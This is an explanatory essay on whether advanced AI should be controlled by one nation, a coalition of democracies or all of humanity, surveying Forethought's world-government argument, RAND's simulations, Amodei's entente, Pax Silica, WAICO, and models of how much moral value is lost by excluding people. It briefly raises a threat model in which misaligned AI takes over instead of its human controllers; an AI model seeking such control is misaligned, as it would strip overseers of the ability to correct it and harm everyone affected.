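# Control of advanced AI by one nation, a coalition of democracies or all of humanity

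## The three options and what is at stake

Advanced AI could give whoever controls it first a great deal of power over everyone else, possibly permanently. Proposals for who should control it fall into three groups. One government could have the final say over the most powerful systems, a group of democracies could share that authority, or every country or every person could be included from the start. The choice matters most if the first controllers gain a lead that nobody can undo, and researchers disagree about how likely that is.

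### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work that people do, and more cheaply. This definition follows *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. It sets a much higher bar than some people have in mind. Forethought's own *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* requires only that AI match the most capable humans at cognitive tasks, which leaves out manual work and cost.

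Whether AGI already exists depends on how demanding the definition is. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of its GPT-6 Astra model that he personally thought "we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. This is a strong result, but it falls short of showing that Astra can do essentially all useful work, much of which happens away from a computer.

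Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess.

Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, an actor has a decisive strategic advantage when its advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). These advantages need not be military, and the actor may choose not to use them.

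Lock-in is an arrangement of power or values that becomes very hard to reverse. *What is lock-in?* collects several versions. In one, a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. In the physicist Jess Riedel's narrower version, AGI underpins a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, and that agency's values do not change. A country could have a decisive strategic advantage for ten years and then lose it or give it up without locking anything in. The worry is that a holder who wanted to make the advantage permanent could do so.

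### How an AI project could become a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how the first organisation to build AGI might end up governing the world without anyone planning it. The note is a work in progress with tentative policy conclusions, but its argument is clear enough to check step by step.

Developers must first decide what an AI system should do and whose instructions it should follow, and they write this down in a document known as a constitution or model specification. No document covers every case, so somebody has to resolve the unclear ones, and somebody has to be able to amend the text. The obvious candidate is the project's governing board. A board with that authority over the first AGI will also have it, by default, over the later systems the project builds.

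An intelligence explosion then follows, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which do the next round of research faster. If the explosion is large enough, the project moves quickly from AGI to superintelligence while everyone else still has roughly what they had before. Forethought offers a list, which it calls speculative, of what the project might then be able to do: automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very fast, disarm other powers without bloodshed, stop others from building superintelligence, or seize the resources of space and keep everyone else out. Stopping others from building superintelligence matters most for lasting control, because a project that can do that keeps its lead even if half of the other items prove impossible.

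Unless other actors restrain the project in time, it now has a decisive strategic advantage. It might hand power back, for instance by publishing its models or giving them to political leaders. But the choice would be its own, which would make it a de facto world government, even though nobody had voted for it and it might have reached that position without invading anyone.

How easily outsiders can restrain an AI project depends partly on who runs it. A company operates inside a state that has an army, can monitor the company, and can take it over once it looks too powerful. A government project has no such authority above it, though foreign governments could still threaten war or withhold the components needed to make chips, and so force the leader to share its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system). Forethought expects such threats to work less well against a consortium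 of governments. A consortium would have more force of its own, might contain the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer potential adversaries outside. The main reason to prefer a coalition to a single state is that its members can restrain each other, but outsiders would find it harder to restrain than any single state.

### Fast, sustained and concentrated

The argument depends on a jump in capability that is fast, sustained and concentrated. If it is slow, rivals will catch up or intervene. If it isn't sustained, the leader will end up somewhat ahead rather than overwhelmingly ahead. If the project has to rely on third parties to achieve it, they could demand a share in return. Forethought considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely, but claims only that current evidence cannot rule out a high degree of each of these properties.

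How concentrated the jump would be depends on which part of AI development drives it. *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates three feedback loops. AI can improve AI software, design better chips and, with robots, build more chips. If better software is enough, power concentrates among the owners of the chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States. If progress also needs better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have bargaining power. If it needs factories as well, China and the Gulf states probably gain influence too, and power spreads across much of industry.

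The same paper estimates how much each loop could increase effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software efficiency, before reaching physical limits. Software could add about 13 orders of magnitude (a factor of ten trillion), chip design about 6 more, and chip production about 5 more on Earth. Thirteen orders of magnitude would equal roughly four jumps as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The software loop, which concentrates power most, is likely to start first because it has the shortest delays and will probably be the first that AI can run unaided. The paper considers it more likely than not that this loop can keep accelerating without new chips.

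There is also an economic route. Forethought considers a country whose growth speeds up as it grows, because AI lets it turn output into more labour, which makes more output. Its simple model is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. In this equation the growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so the larger economy always grows faster. The formula gives infinite output at t = 1/(kY₀), which means that a country starting with twice the output gets there in half the time. No real economy would follow the curve to its end, but two economies on it would not keep their relative sizes, as they would under ordinary exponential growth. The leader's share of the world economy would approach 100%.

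Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it tried to pull away alone, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output. The United States might reach that share after building AGI, but the United States and its allies together already have it. Copying is a more serious obstacle, because followers can adopt in a few years what the leader took decades to discover. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. This would most likely take the form of an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on AI chips. Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much, and if they are right, neither a country nor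 a bloc could outgrow the world this way.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, examines how often a head start would last. It simulates a leading and a following bloc 4,000 times over twenty years, with the leader starting 3 to 24 months ahead in technology, deployment and hardware. In about a fifth of the runs, the two blocs were converging. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. In the rest, the gap was widening slowly, and after twenty years the leader was on average only 30% richer.

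These shares are not estimates of probability, because Sytsma drew each parameter evenly from a deliberately wide range. The parameter that determines whether a technological lead reinforces itself ranged from −0.30 to 0.5, with any value above zero making the lead self-reinforcing. About five in eight runs therefore had a self-reinforcing lead by construction, and those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. The simulation is weak evidence of how likely dominance is, but better evidence of what dominance depends on, because extreme gaps were rare without a self-reinforcing lead. Where the lead did reinforce itself, even a strong campaign to deny the leader technology and hardware prevented the hundredfold gap in only about 12% of cases if it began once the leader was five times richer.

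Sytsma also distinguishes economic dominance from the power to coerce. A much poorer rival may still be able to deter an attack, so the world-government scenario requires the ability to neutralise other countries' defences as well as a large economic lead. If any of the three conditions fails badly, several powers will probably have advanced AI at once, and no single project will be able to decide the future for everyone.

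### The three options

Under single-state control, one government has the final say over the most powerful AI. It may consult its allies and sell them access, but it does not need their agreement.

In a democratic coalition, also called an entente, a group of democracies shares the final say and admits others on its own terms. Forethought prefers this option, partly because it thinks extending power from a coalition to the whole world adds little moral diversity.

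Humanity-wide inclusion gives every country or person a share in the decisions, the benefits or both from the start. A project under the United Nations would be one form. A fund that paid every person an equal dividend but left the decisions to a few governments would be a much more limited one.

Actual plans can mix these options. The treaty that Forethought drafted comes close to single-state control for ordinary decisions, because the United States has 52% of the votes and can carry them alone. It works as a coalition for major decisions, such as what values the AI should have, because these need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members.

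The words "from the start" also matter because, if a coalition only promises to admit everyone later, nobody outside can make it keep that promise once it has a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues for a similar reason that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion begins.

### A say, a benefit and protection

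"Including" a country can mean giving it a say in decisions, giving it a share of the benefits, or protecting it from harm. People often treat these as the same thing, but a country can have any one without the other two.

Suppose a coalition controls superintelligence and offers Uruguay a treaty. If the treaty gave Uruguay only one vote in a hundred on the governing board, Uruguay would have a say, but the other members could outvote it on everything, including what happens in Uruguay. If it granted only a yearly payment from AI revenues, Uruguayans would be rich, but the coalition could still overrule their parliament. If it contained only a binding pledge never to use AI against Uruguay's territory or government, the country would be safe, but it would have no part in the new wealth or in any decision about the wider future.

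Forethought's plan similarly distinguishes benefits, protection and formal power. Countries that stay outside the project but agree not to train frontier models get cheap access to AI, trade in AI products and a share of the equity. They are also protected by a separate commitment not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Forethought is reluctant, however, to give authoritarian states much formal power.

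The three options also differ in how secure people's benefits and protection are over time. Outsiders, meaning living people who are subject to the controllers' decisions but have no vote on them, keep both only as long as the controllers remain willing, unless something outside the controllers' reach enforces the terms. A vote offers more lasting security if it is large enough to block a decision, but one vote in a hundred is too small to do that.

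### If the AI does what its controllers want

The choice among the three options matters much only if AI systems can be made to do what their controllers want. Otherwise, the first project's AI might govern the world instead of the people running the project.

The assumption is convenient, but it favours some options over others. According to Forethought, a coalition that pools its members' resources could have a longer lead than the United States alone, and so more room to pause when a system looks dangerous. It would also be more bureaucratic, which could lead to mistakes that let AI take over, and it would have more places from which a spy could steal the weights. A footnote in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, the version of the world-government note posted on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason for setting the problem aside anyway. Designs for an AI project, it says, probably differ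 less in their risk of misaligned AI than in their risk of turning into an autocracy, though this is a judgement without data behind it.

A reader of that version objected that even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would not keep humans in charge for long, because the people who command it could soon make themselves just as intelligent and stop being human in any familiar sense. That may be true, but those people would still make the first decisions, and the three options differ in who they are and whom they answer to.

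Anyone who has to make that choice needs answers to these questions:

1. How much value is lost when some people have no part in the decisions?
2. How far do values differ between countries, as opposed to within them?
3. Would people endorse liberal democratic values if they had more knowledge and time to reflect?
4. Does a democracy stay democratic once it dominates its rivals?
5. Does an alliance hold together after it has won?
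6. How do dominant democracies treat people who have no vote?
7. What does shutting rivals out do to safety and to the risk of war?
8. What does including everyone cost in vetoes, deadlock and weak agreements?
9. Can a coalition bind itself to share the benefits and admit new members?

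## Who proposes what, and the blocs that exist in 2026

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has made the best-known case for a democratic coalition, and critics have directed much of their criticism at him. He has a commercial stake, since Anthropic sells frontier models and the chip controls he favours hold back its Chinese competitors. Governments have formed two blocs, and neither is much like the coalition he proposes.

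### Amodei's coalition

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in which democracies would secure the AI supply chain, build up quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. They would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share its benefits with a growing group of countries that supported the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. Eventually, even the adversaries would be better off accepting this offer than continuing to compete.

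Amodei returned to the idea in more detail in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He expects powerful AI to become any country's main source of military and economic strength. He suggests that a country three years behind could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He also thinks AI could make autocratic repression permanent, so he considers it more important than before that the strongest states are democracies, or at least have firm protections against such repression.

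Members of the coalition would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would defend each other with AI and against adversaries' AI by jointly producing enough cyberdefences, drones and classified computing capacity. They would coordinate safety rules so that companies faced compatible standards in every member country. They would also spread the economic gains, for instance by harmonising the approval of new medicines. If AI destroyed jobs in one member's economy, the others would help stabilise that economy.

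Coalition members would also have to reject AI-powered repression. For the United States, Amodei proposes that courts and legislatures oversee autonomous weapons, that the government never use fully autonomous weapons at home, and that it stop buying personal data in bulk for surveillance. He also wants anyone facing government action to have access to AI as capable as the government's own. Other coalition members would need similar safeguards.

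Amodei's coalition would begin with democracies that already agree, then admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet its standards. Membership should become steadily more attractive and staying outside steadily less so. Ideally the whole world would join. If it doesn't, he argues, democracies will at least be in the best position to contain and outcompete regimes that still rely on repression.

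Under the 2024 version, partners received benefits in return for supporting the promotion of democracy. Under the 2026 version, they must meet standards instead, so a monarchy could in principle qualify without ever holding an election. This makes it more plausible that everyone could eventually join, but there would be no voters to hold a monarch to a promise not to use AI for repression.

Amodei is vaguer about who would decide. Member governments would coordinate their policies, but each would stay fully in charge of its own country. He proposes neither a voting rule nor a joint authority over the most powerful models. Read literally, this leaves the United States government in charge of American AI companies, and he wants it to have the power to block the release of dangerous models. Japan would get chips and protection, but no right to decide what values an American superintelligence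 should have. Free access to chips would let Japan train its own model, which would help a lot if progress is gradual but much less in a fast intelligence explosion, where a model that arrives a year late may make no difference. Members would therefore share the benefits and the defence, but decision-making could end up close to single-state control.

### American leadership

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most widely read case for American leadership in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expected the United States government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. He argued that a lead of even a few months in superintelligence could decide a military contest, and that a comfortable lead would leave time to make the systems safe.

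Aschenbrenner proposed that America work with an inner circle of allies and give other countries a share of the peaceful benefits. He modelled the inner circle on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain pooled their work on the atomic bomb and agreed not to use it against others without each other's consent. That clause gave Britain, the junior partner, a veto over the most important decision, at least on paper, and Amodei's coalition has no equivalent.

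The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) adopts the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Under the plan, the United States offers its hardware, models, software and standards to any country willing to join an American AI alliance, and officials are to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Partners are mainly customers. The plan is still more generous in one respect than the previous administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which capped exports of advanced chips to most countries and which the government rescinded in May 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the later American promise of access to the "full stack" of AI technology as a reversal, with no licensing requirements attached so far.

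### Two objections to the coalition

The physicist Max Tegmark attacked the 2024 proposal within weeks, in *The Hopium Wars: the AGI Entente Delusion*. He argued that an entente means a race to AGI, which nobody would win because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He wanted the United States and China each to impose safety standards on their own companies, out of self-interest, and to develop AI tools that people can control. Most of this objection no longer applies if developers can make AI do what its controllers want, but shutting China out could still give it a reason to hurry.

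In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), Jordan Ryan, a former United Nations official, makes a different objection, which applies even if control is possible. He welcomes Amodei's call for governments to be able to stop dangerous models. But a pathogen designed with the help of AI would threaten people whatever their government's alliances, and Ryan thinks a closed group of states will struggle to provide two things needed to manage such a risk.

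One problem for a coalition is verification. Inspectors need access to wherever the danger is, which may well be in a country the coalition doesn't trust. The coalition can inspect its own data centres, but it would need China's consent to inspect Chinese ones, and China has little reason to agree to rules it had no part in writing.

Ryan also raises legitimacy, arguing that those who must comply with rules should have some part in making them. Developing countries, many badly exposed to biological and cyber attacks, appear in Amodei's account of geopolitics only as recipients of benefits. Ryan says this hurts democracies in particular, because their claim to write rules for others rests on letting others take part.

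The argument from verification seems to me the stronger of the two for practical purposes, though it supports less than Ryan wants.

Ryan cites the nuclear age as a precedent, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency covered rivals as well as friends. But that treaty, which nearly every country has joined, lets only five members keep nuclear weapons. A coalition could similarly keep the final say over AI while agreeing to a worldwide inspection agency.

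Legitimacy matters most while outsiders can still refuse to cooperate. A coalition with a decisive strategic advantage could enforce its rules even on people who thought them illegitimate. Ryan's argument would then rest on what outsiders deserve rather than on the coalition's need for their cooperation.

Ryan raises one difficulty with his own view. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft protocol for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, and the negotiations collapsed after a decade of work. He concludes that governments should start designing verification early. He proposes a United Nations process on verifying frontier AI, a central role for the most exposed states in setting standards, and inspection methods that can work between rivals. He would also give a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any single coalition the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and, where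 necessary, restrict them, which would give it real power over what AI companies may deploy. He does not specify how this body would vote, which is much of the difficulty.

### Proposals that include everyone

The United Nations has started with information and discussion. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI each year, and the Dialogue brings governments and others together to discuss AI governance. The panel's reports may not prescribe policy, and the Assembly limited the work to non-military uses. Every country can take part, but neither body would restrain a state or company on its way to dominance.

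China's alternative is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 and 29 countries founded in Shanghai a year later. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces WAICO's doctrine to a position paper that China took to the United Nations in July 2026. The doctrine centres on digital sovereignty, meaning that each country may choose how to develop AI and others should respect that choice. At the Shanghai summit, President Xi Jinping argued that no single country should monopolise AI.

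WAICO's planned work is more modest. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a body that links the communications authorities of post-Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

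Neither digital sovereignty nor Amodei's standards give people in autocracies a say of their own. Digital sovereignty protects governments, so a Belarusian has a voice in WAICO only if the government of Belarus chooses to pass it on. The doctrine also gives other members no ground to object if that government uses AI to watch its citizens. Amodei's standards would exclude such a government, but its citizens would then have no voice.

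Britain made the most recent proposal on 30 November 2026. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, published by the Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham called on all nations to accept that principle. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact does not address which humans should control AI, so a single government with complete command of a superintelligence could satisfy the demand for human oversight. Independent checks might constrain that government, depending on who carried them out and what they could stop. The G20 is a forum of large economies, so most countries would have to join a text that others had negotiated.

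### Who belongs to which bloc

Pax Silica, the American-led grouping for AI supply chains, is the closest existing match to Amodei's coalition. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank, lists seven countries as the first to sign, in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* also includes the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) among the first signers. ITIF's list is more likely to be right, because the Hudson Institute (2026) names Qatar and the UAE as the eighth and ninth to sign.

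Pax Silica had 24 member countries at the end of June 2026 and 25 after Italy signed on 31 July. The figure of 27 that circulated by November appears to also count the European Union and the Netherlands. The European Commission signed for the EU in June, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The Netherlands, by most accounts, takes part without having signed.

Three of the 25 members are plainly not democracies. Ruling families govern Qatar and the UAE, and Kazakhstan, listed as a member in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026), holds elections without real competition. Whether some other members count as democracies depends on the definition. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg has for several years classed India, Singapore and El Salvador as electoral autocracies, which hold multiparty elections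 but fall short on fairness or basic freedoms. Other indices class India as a flawed democracy.

India's status matters far more than any other country's, because it has about 1.45 billion of the roughly 2.5 billion people in the 25 countries. If India counts as a democracy, about 98% of the people in Pax Silica live in one, even if Singapore and El Salvador don't count. Under V-Dem's classification, only about 40% do. A coalition that admitted only undisputed democracies would lose more than half of its population and much of its claim to speak for a large part of humanity.

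In November 2026 a smaller group went further by signing the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) names ten signers, which are the seven founders of Pax Silica plus Qatar, the UAE and India. They were also the first ten countries to sign the original Pax Silica declaration. Early signing therefore predicts membership in this group better than democracy does, since the group includes the Gulf monarchies Qatar and the UAE but not Germany, Sweden, Finland or Norway. *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the signers will set up five working groups to protect strategic technologies and critical infrastructure, with no immediate restrictions on trade.

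WAICO is more authoritarian, but not all its members are autocracies. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Brazil among the founders, alongside Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela. Nine more countries had joined by mid-August, bringing the total to 38. Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Brunei and Togo signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The total was still 38 on 9 November, when the state news agency Xinhua reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) that China had been the first to ratify the agreement. China's foreign ministry was then still working to get the organisation running.

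Kazakhstan belongs to both blocs. Dual membership may become harder, since Stanciuc reports that Washington was drafting a letter in August telling 35 countries they could not be in both camps. Most countries are in neither bloc. The two have about 62 members together, which leaves out roughly 130 of the 193 UN members, or about 110 if the European Union's signature counts for all its member states.

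### What members can decide

Members of these groups get quite different things, and the proposals differ just as much:

| | A say | Benefits | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's coalition | Coordination; no voting rule | Chips, equipment, faster spread of economic gains | Mutual defence |
| Pax Silica | Consultation; no vote | Investment, and an intention to give access to technology | Cooperation on securing technology and infrastructure |
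| WAICO | Membership of a treaty body; little power over AI developers | Training, shared standards, open-source software | Respect for digital sovereignty, as a principle |
| UN panel and dialogue | A place in the discussion | Shared evidence | None |
| Ryan's proposed body | A part in setting standards | Not specified | Power to restrict dangerous systems |

The Pax Silica Declaration, which NE Global prints in full, creates no council, secretariat or vote. Its signers "affirm", "recognize", "encourage" and "intend". For a country without its own frontier models, the most important provision is that signers will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners". *Pax Silica*, by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, calls the text a non-binding declaration of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies. Signing gives a country no vote on American export controls or on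 what American companies train their models to do. The declaration doesn't promise to defend signers or require them to promise anything about repression.

Pax Silica even runs counter to Amodei's plan on safety rules. He wants mandatory testing of powerful models and a government that can block them. By August, 35 countries had signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement under the initiative. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes them as committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation.

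WAICO has a firmer legal basis. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation, founded by treaty and committed to "extensive consultation and joint contribution". Members will probably get votes on its budget and technical standards. But none of the functions that RCC lists would let Indonesia or Brazil stop a Chinese company from training a model, or help write that model's constitution. Support for open-source software could be worth more to them than a vote, because a country that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever Beijing later decides, though it would still depend on Chinese developers for the next one.

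For now, a country's influence over the leading AI projects comes mostly from what it can withhold. The Netherlands licenses exports of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. Both have more leverage over American AI than most countries that have signed the Pax Silica declaration, such as El Salvador, which has nothing comparable to withhold. The Netherlands has by most accounts not signed, and Taiwan attended the launch only as a guest.

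## Measuring the value lost when people are left out

A coalition of the countries with the most leverage over AI would leave out most of humanity. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* lists eight likely members: the United States, Canada, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Together they have about 760 million people, or 9% of the world's 8.2 billion. Excluding the other 91% could make the future much less valuable or barely change its value, depending on how value grows as more people share power.

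### Orders of magnitude

Forethought thinks a coalition of democracies would capture most of the benefit of including everyone, so the priority is to avoid autocracy. Going from a single ruler to a hundred million represented people increases the number of people by eight orders of magnitude. Going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more (1.9 if the coalition has a hundred million people, 1.0 if it has 760 million).

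Forethought's note treats value as proportional to the logarithm of the number of people represented. The coalition scores log₁₀(760 million) ≈ 8.9 and the whole world scores 9.9, so the coalition gets 90% of the value. If value were proportional to the number of people instead, the coalition would get 9%. Almost all of the disagreement comes from the choice of scale, and the note gives no argument for the logarithm.

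Forethought's later piece, *The value of moral diversity*, comes closer to justifying the logarithm. Suppose a great benefit arrives only once enough people share power, and the number needed is unknown but equally likely to fall within any order of magnitude. Each tenfold increase in the number of people sharing power then adds the same amount to the chance of success, so that chance grows with the logarithm of the number. If the threshold lies somewhere between one person and ten billion, the coalition has an 89% chance of reaching it and the whole world has a 99% chance.

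But Forethought doubts the threshold is that high. In its models, most benefits stop growing by about a million power holders, and the best number is between 10,000 and a million. A coalition of 760 million is far beyond that point, so in these models adding everyone else would gain nothing. The models rest on rough guesses about how common various kinds of people are. Forethought suspects the best number is actually higher, partly because the models leave out unfairness and the tendency of the wrong people to seize power.

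A bigger problem with applying these models to countries is that they treat a power holder as someone who controls resources and can spend or trade them freely, which an ordinary voter does not. If only national leaders really decide, one leader scores 0, the coalition's eight leaders score 0.9, and the leaders of all 193 UN members score 2.3. The step from the coalition to the whole world (1.4 orders of magnitude) is then larger than the step from one ruler to the coalition (0.9). This is a poor argument for giving every autocrat a seat, since national leaders are not a random sample of humanity. Still, the eight orders of magnitude are real only if ordinary citizens influence what the coalition does.

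The logarithm also gives a single ruler a score of zero, which some people dispute. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* argues that most people are basically good when they are safe, so a ruler with absolute security and a truthful, loyal superintelligence would probably become a better person over time, with a 1–10% risk of a very bad outcome. If that is right, the number of people who share control hardly matters, on a logarithmic scale or any other.

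Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, reports that a surprising number of early readers held a similar view. MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree, because people who have done little moral reflection may have similar views now but could end up far apart after much more of it, like walkers who are ten metres from the same starting point and have a hundred miles to go. A ruler may also choose advisers who take the ruler's existing values for granted, as politicians do now. If they are right, relying on one person's reflection is risky, but their argument doesn't establish how many people would be enough.

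### The chance that someone holds the right view

One reason to want many people in charge is that one of them may hold a correct view that almost everyone else has missed. The philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen make this point in a draft that *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) discusses. They argue that most unusual moral visions are mistaken, but a few, such as early opposition to slavery, turn out to be advances.

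If a fraction p of people hold such a view, and a coalition of n people is a random sample of humanity, the chance that it contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If one person in a million holds a view, a coalition of 760 million people would include about 760 who hold it, and the chance that it would include none is around 10⁻³³⁰. Even a coalition a hundred times smaller would have a 99.95% chance of including at least one. A single ruler would have a one-in-a-million chance of holding the view.

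Forethought estimates the share of people who would devote most of their resources to the correct values by multiplying the chances of strong commitment (0.1–50%), a good process of reflection (10–50%) and the right starting intuitions (1–100%). The result ranges from one person in four to one in a million, which is about the lowest share in Forethought's models.

Countries aren't random samples of humanity, though. If the view is a thousand times rarer inside the coalition than in the world as a whole, the expected number of holders inside falls to 0.76 and the chance of including at least one falls to 53%. If it is ten thousand times rarer, the chance is 7%. A view has to be both very rare and very concentrated to be lost this way. Jains, whose religion teaches them to take great care not to harm animals, number only a few million and live mostly in India. But tens of thousands live in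 the United States and Britain, so the coalition would include their view. The coalition could well miss the moral outlook of a community of a few hundred people in the highlands of Papua New Guinea.

People can also be included and still have little influence. If 760 people scattered across eight countries share a view, they won't elect anyone, and a randomly chosen parliament of 1,000 members would have only a 0.1% chance of including one of them. To have influence, they would have to persuade others or control enough resources to act on their view themselves.

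Sharing power among more people also raises the chance of including someone who wants to destroy everything. Forethought guesses that such people make up between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million of the population. If any one of them could succeed alone, Forethought's model would favour limiting power to about 10,000 people. Forethought thinks it unlikely that one person could do this. The risk is also nearly the same for the coalition as for the whole world, because even at the lowest rate, a random group of 760 million people would almost certainly include such a person.

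Coverage is therefore a strong reason to prefer a coalition to a single ruler, but only a weak reason to extend the coalition to everyone, unless important views are both rare and found only in the countries left out.

### What happens to each view's share

Now suppose that 20% of the world's people hold a view, but only 2% of people in the coalition do. Coverage is complete, since 15 million of the coalition's members hold the view. But if every member controls an equal share of resources and spends it on what they value, the view's share of the future falls from 20% to 2%. Its holders lose nine tenths of what they would have had under equal inclusion. The logarithm doesn't reflect any of this loss.

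However, others gain what they lose. Suppose an onlooker thinks this view and the majority view are equally likely to be correct. If everyone is included, the correct view gets either 20% or 80% of the resources, an average of 50%. If only the coalition is included, it gets 2% or 98%, which also averages 50%. If value is proportional to the correct view's share, excluding people doesn't change the value this onlooker expects, but it makes the outcome much riskier.

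In a comment on MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), a reader posting as OscarD argued that choosing a smaller group at random only increases the variance in how much power people with the right values hold. That variance lowers expected value if value is a concave function of their share of power, meaning that the first few per cent are worth more than the last few. MacAskill replied that this was the argument he and Moorhouse had intended.

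Concavity can change the answer substantially. If value grows with the square root of the share, the onlooker's expected value falls from 0.67 with everyone included to 0.57 with only the coalition, a loss of about 16%. That is much less than the nine tenths that the view's holders would lose, but more than the loss with a logarithm.

The share measure therefore favours including all of humanity more than the other measures do, as long as value is concave or there is reason to think the people left out are more likely to be right. How strongly it favours inclusion depends on how much values differ between countries, which surveys can help to measure.

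### What a small share can buy

The first few per cent are likely to matter most if their holders can trade. Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) describes how people with different moral views can make exchanges that both sides think improve the world. Suppose that most people want the Milky Way to be a comfortable utopia for humans, while a small group wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. The majority can keep the Milky Way and let the small group have the distant galaxies, which the majority doesn't much want. Each group then gets nearly everything it cares about, however unequal their starting shares were.

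MacAskill and Moorhouse consider trade the most likely route to a near-best future. They think trade could work even if only one person in a million held the correct view and wanted to act on it. MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) puts that at about 8,000 people today. Superintelligence could help by making contracts that nobody can break and by finding deals that people would otherwise miss.

Trade works badly when both sides want the same resources for incompatible purposes and always want more. Forethought gives the example of two people who value worship but disagree about which god to worship. No compromise can give both most of what they want, and either could probably make a better deal with an environmentalist. Majorities can also ban what a minority values most.

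Threats could do even more damage. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless people who do care hand over resources. If bad outcomes matter a hundred times as much as good ones, spending 1% of all resources on carrying out the worst threats would outweigh all the good done with the other 99%. Including everyone adds possible trading partners, but it also adds people who might make threats.

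Outsiders first need something to trade. A person with no vote, no resources and no protected rights can't obtain even a concession that others could easily make. Someone with a secure claim to a small part of the future's resources might gain a lot by trading, even without a vote. Trade is therefore a reason to give outsiders a share of the benefits under any of the three options, and a weaker reason to give them a share of the decisions. Outsiders would also get better terms by settling that claim early. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues that deals made before people know the outcome tend to reflect mutual benefit, whereas later ones reflect bargaining power.

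### Goods that everyone wants a little

Trade can also work among very many people who each care mostly about something private. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a million people who each own a galaxy and value filling it with copies of themselves a thousand times as much as filling it with flourishing civilisations. Without an agreement, they all make copies. If they all agree to create flourishing civilisations instead, each person gives up one galaxy of copies for a million galaxies of civilisations, each worth a thousandth as much to them, and is a thousand times better off.

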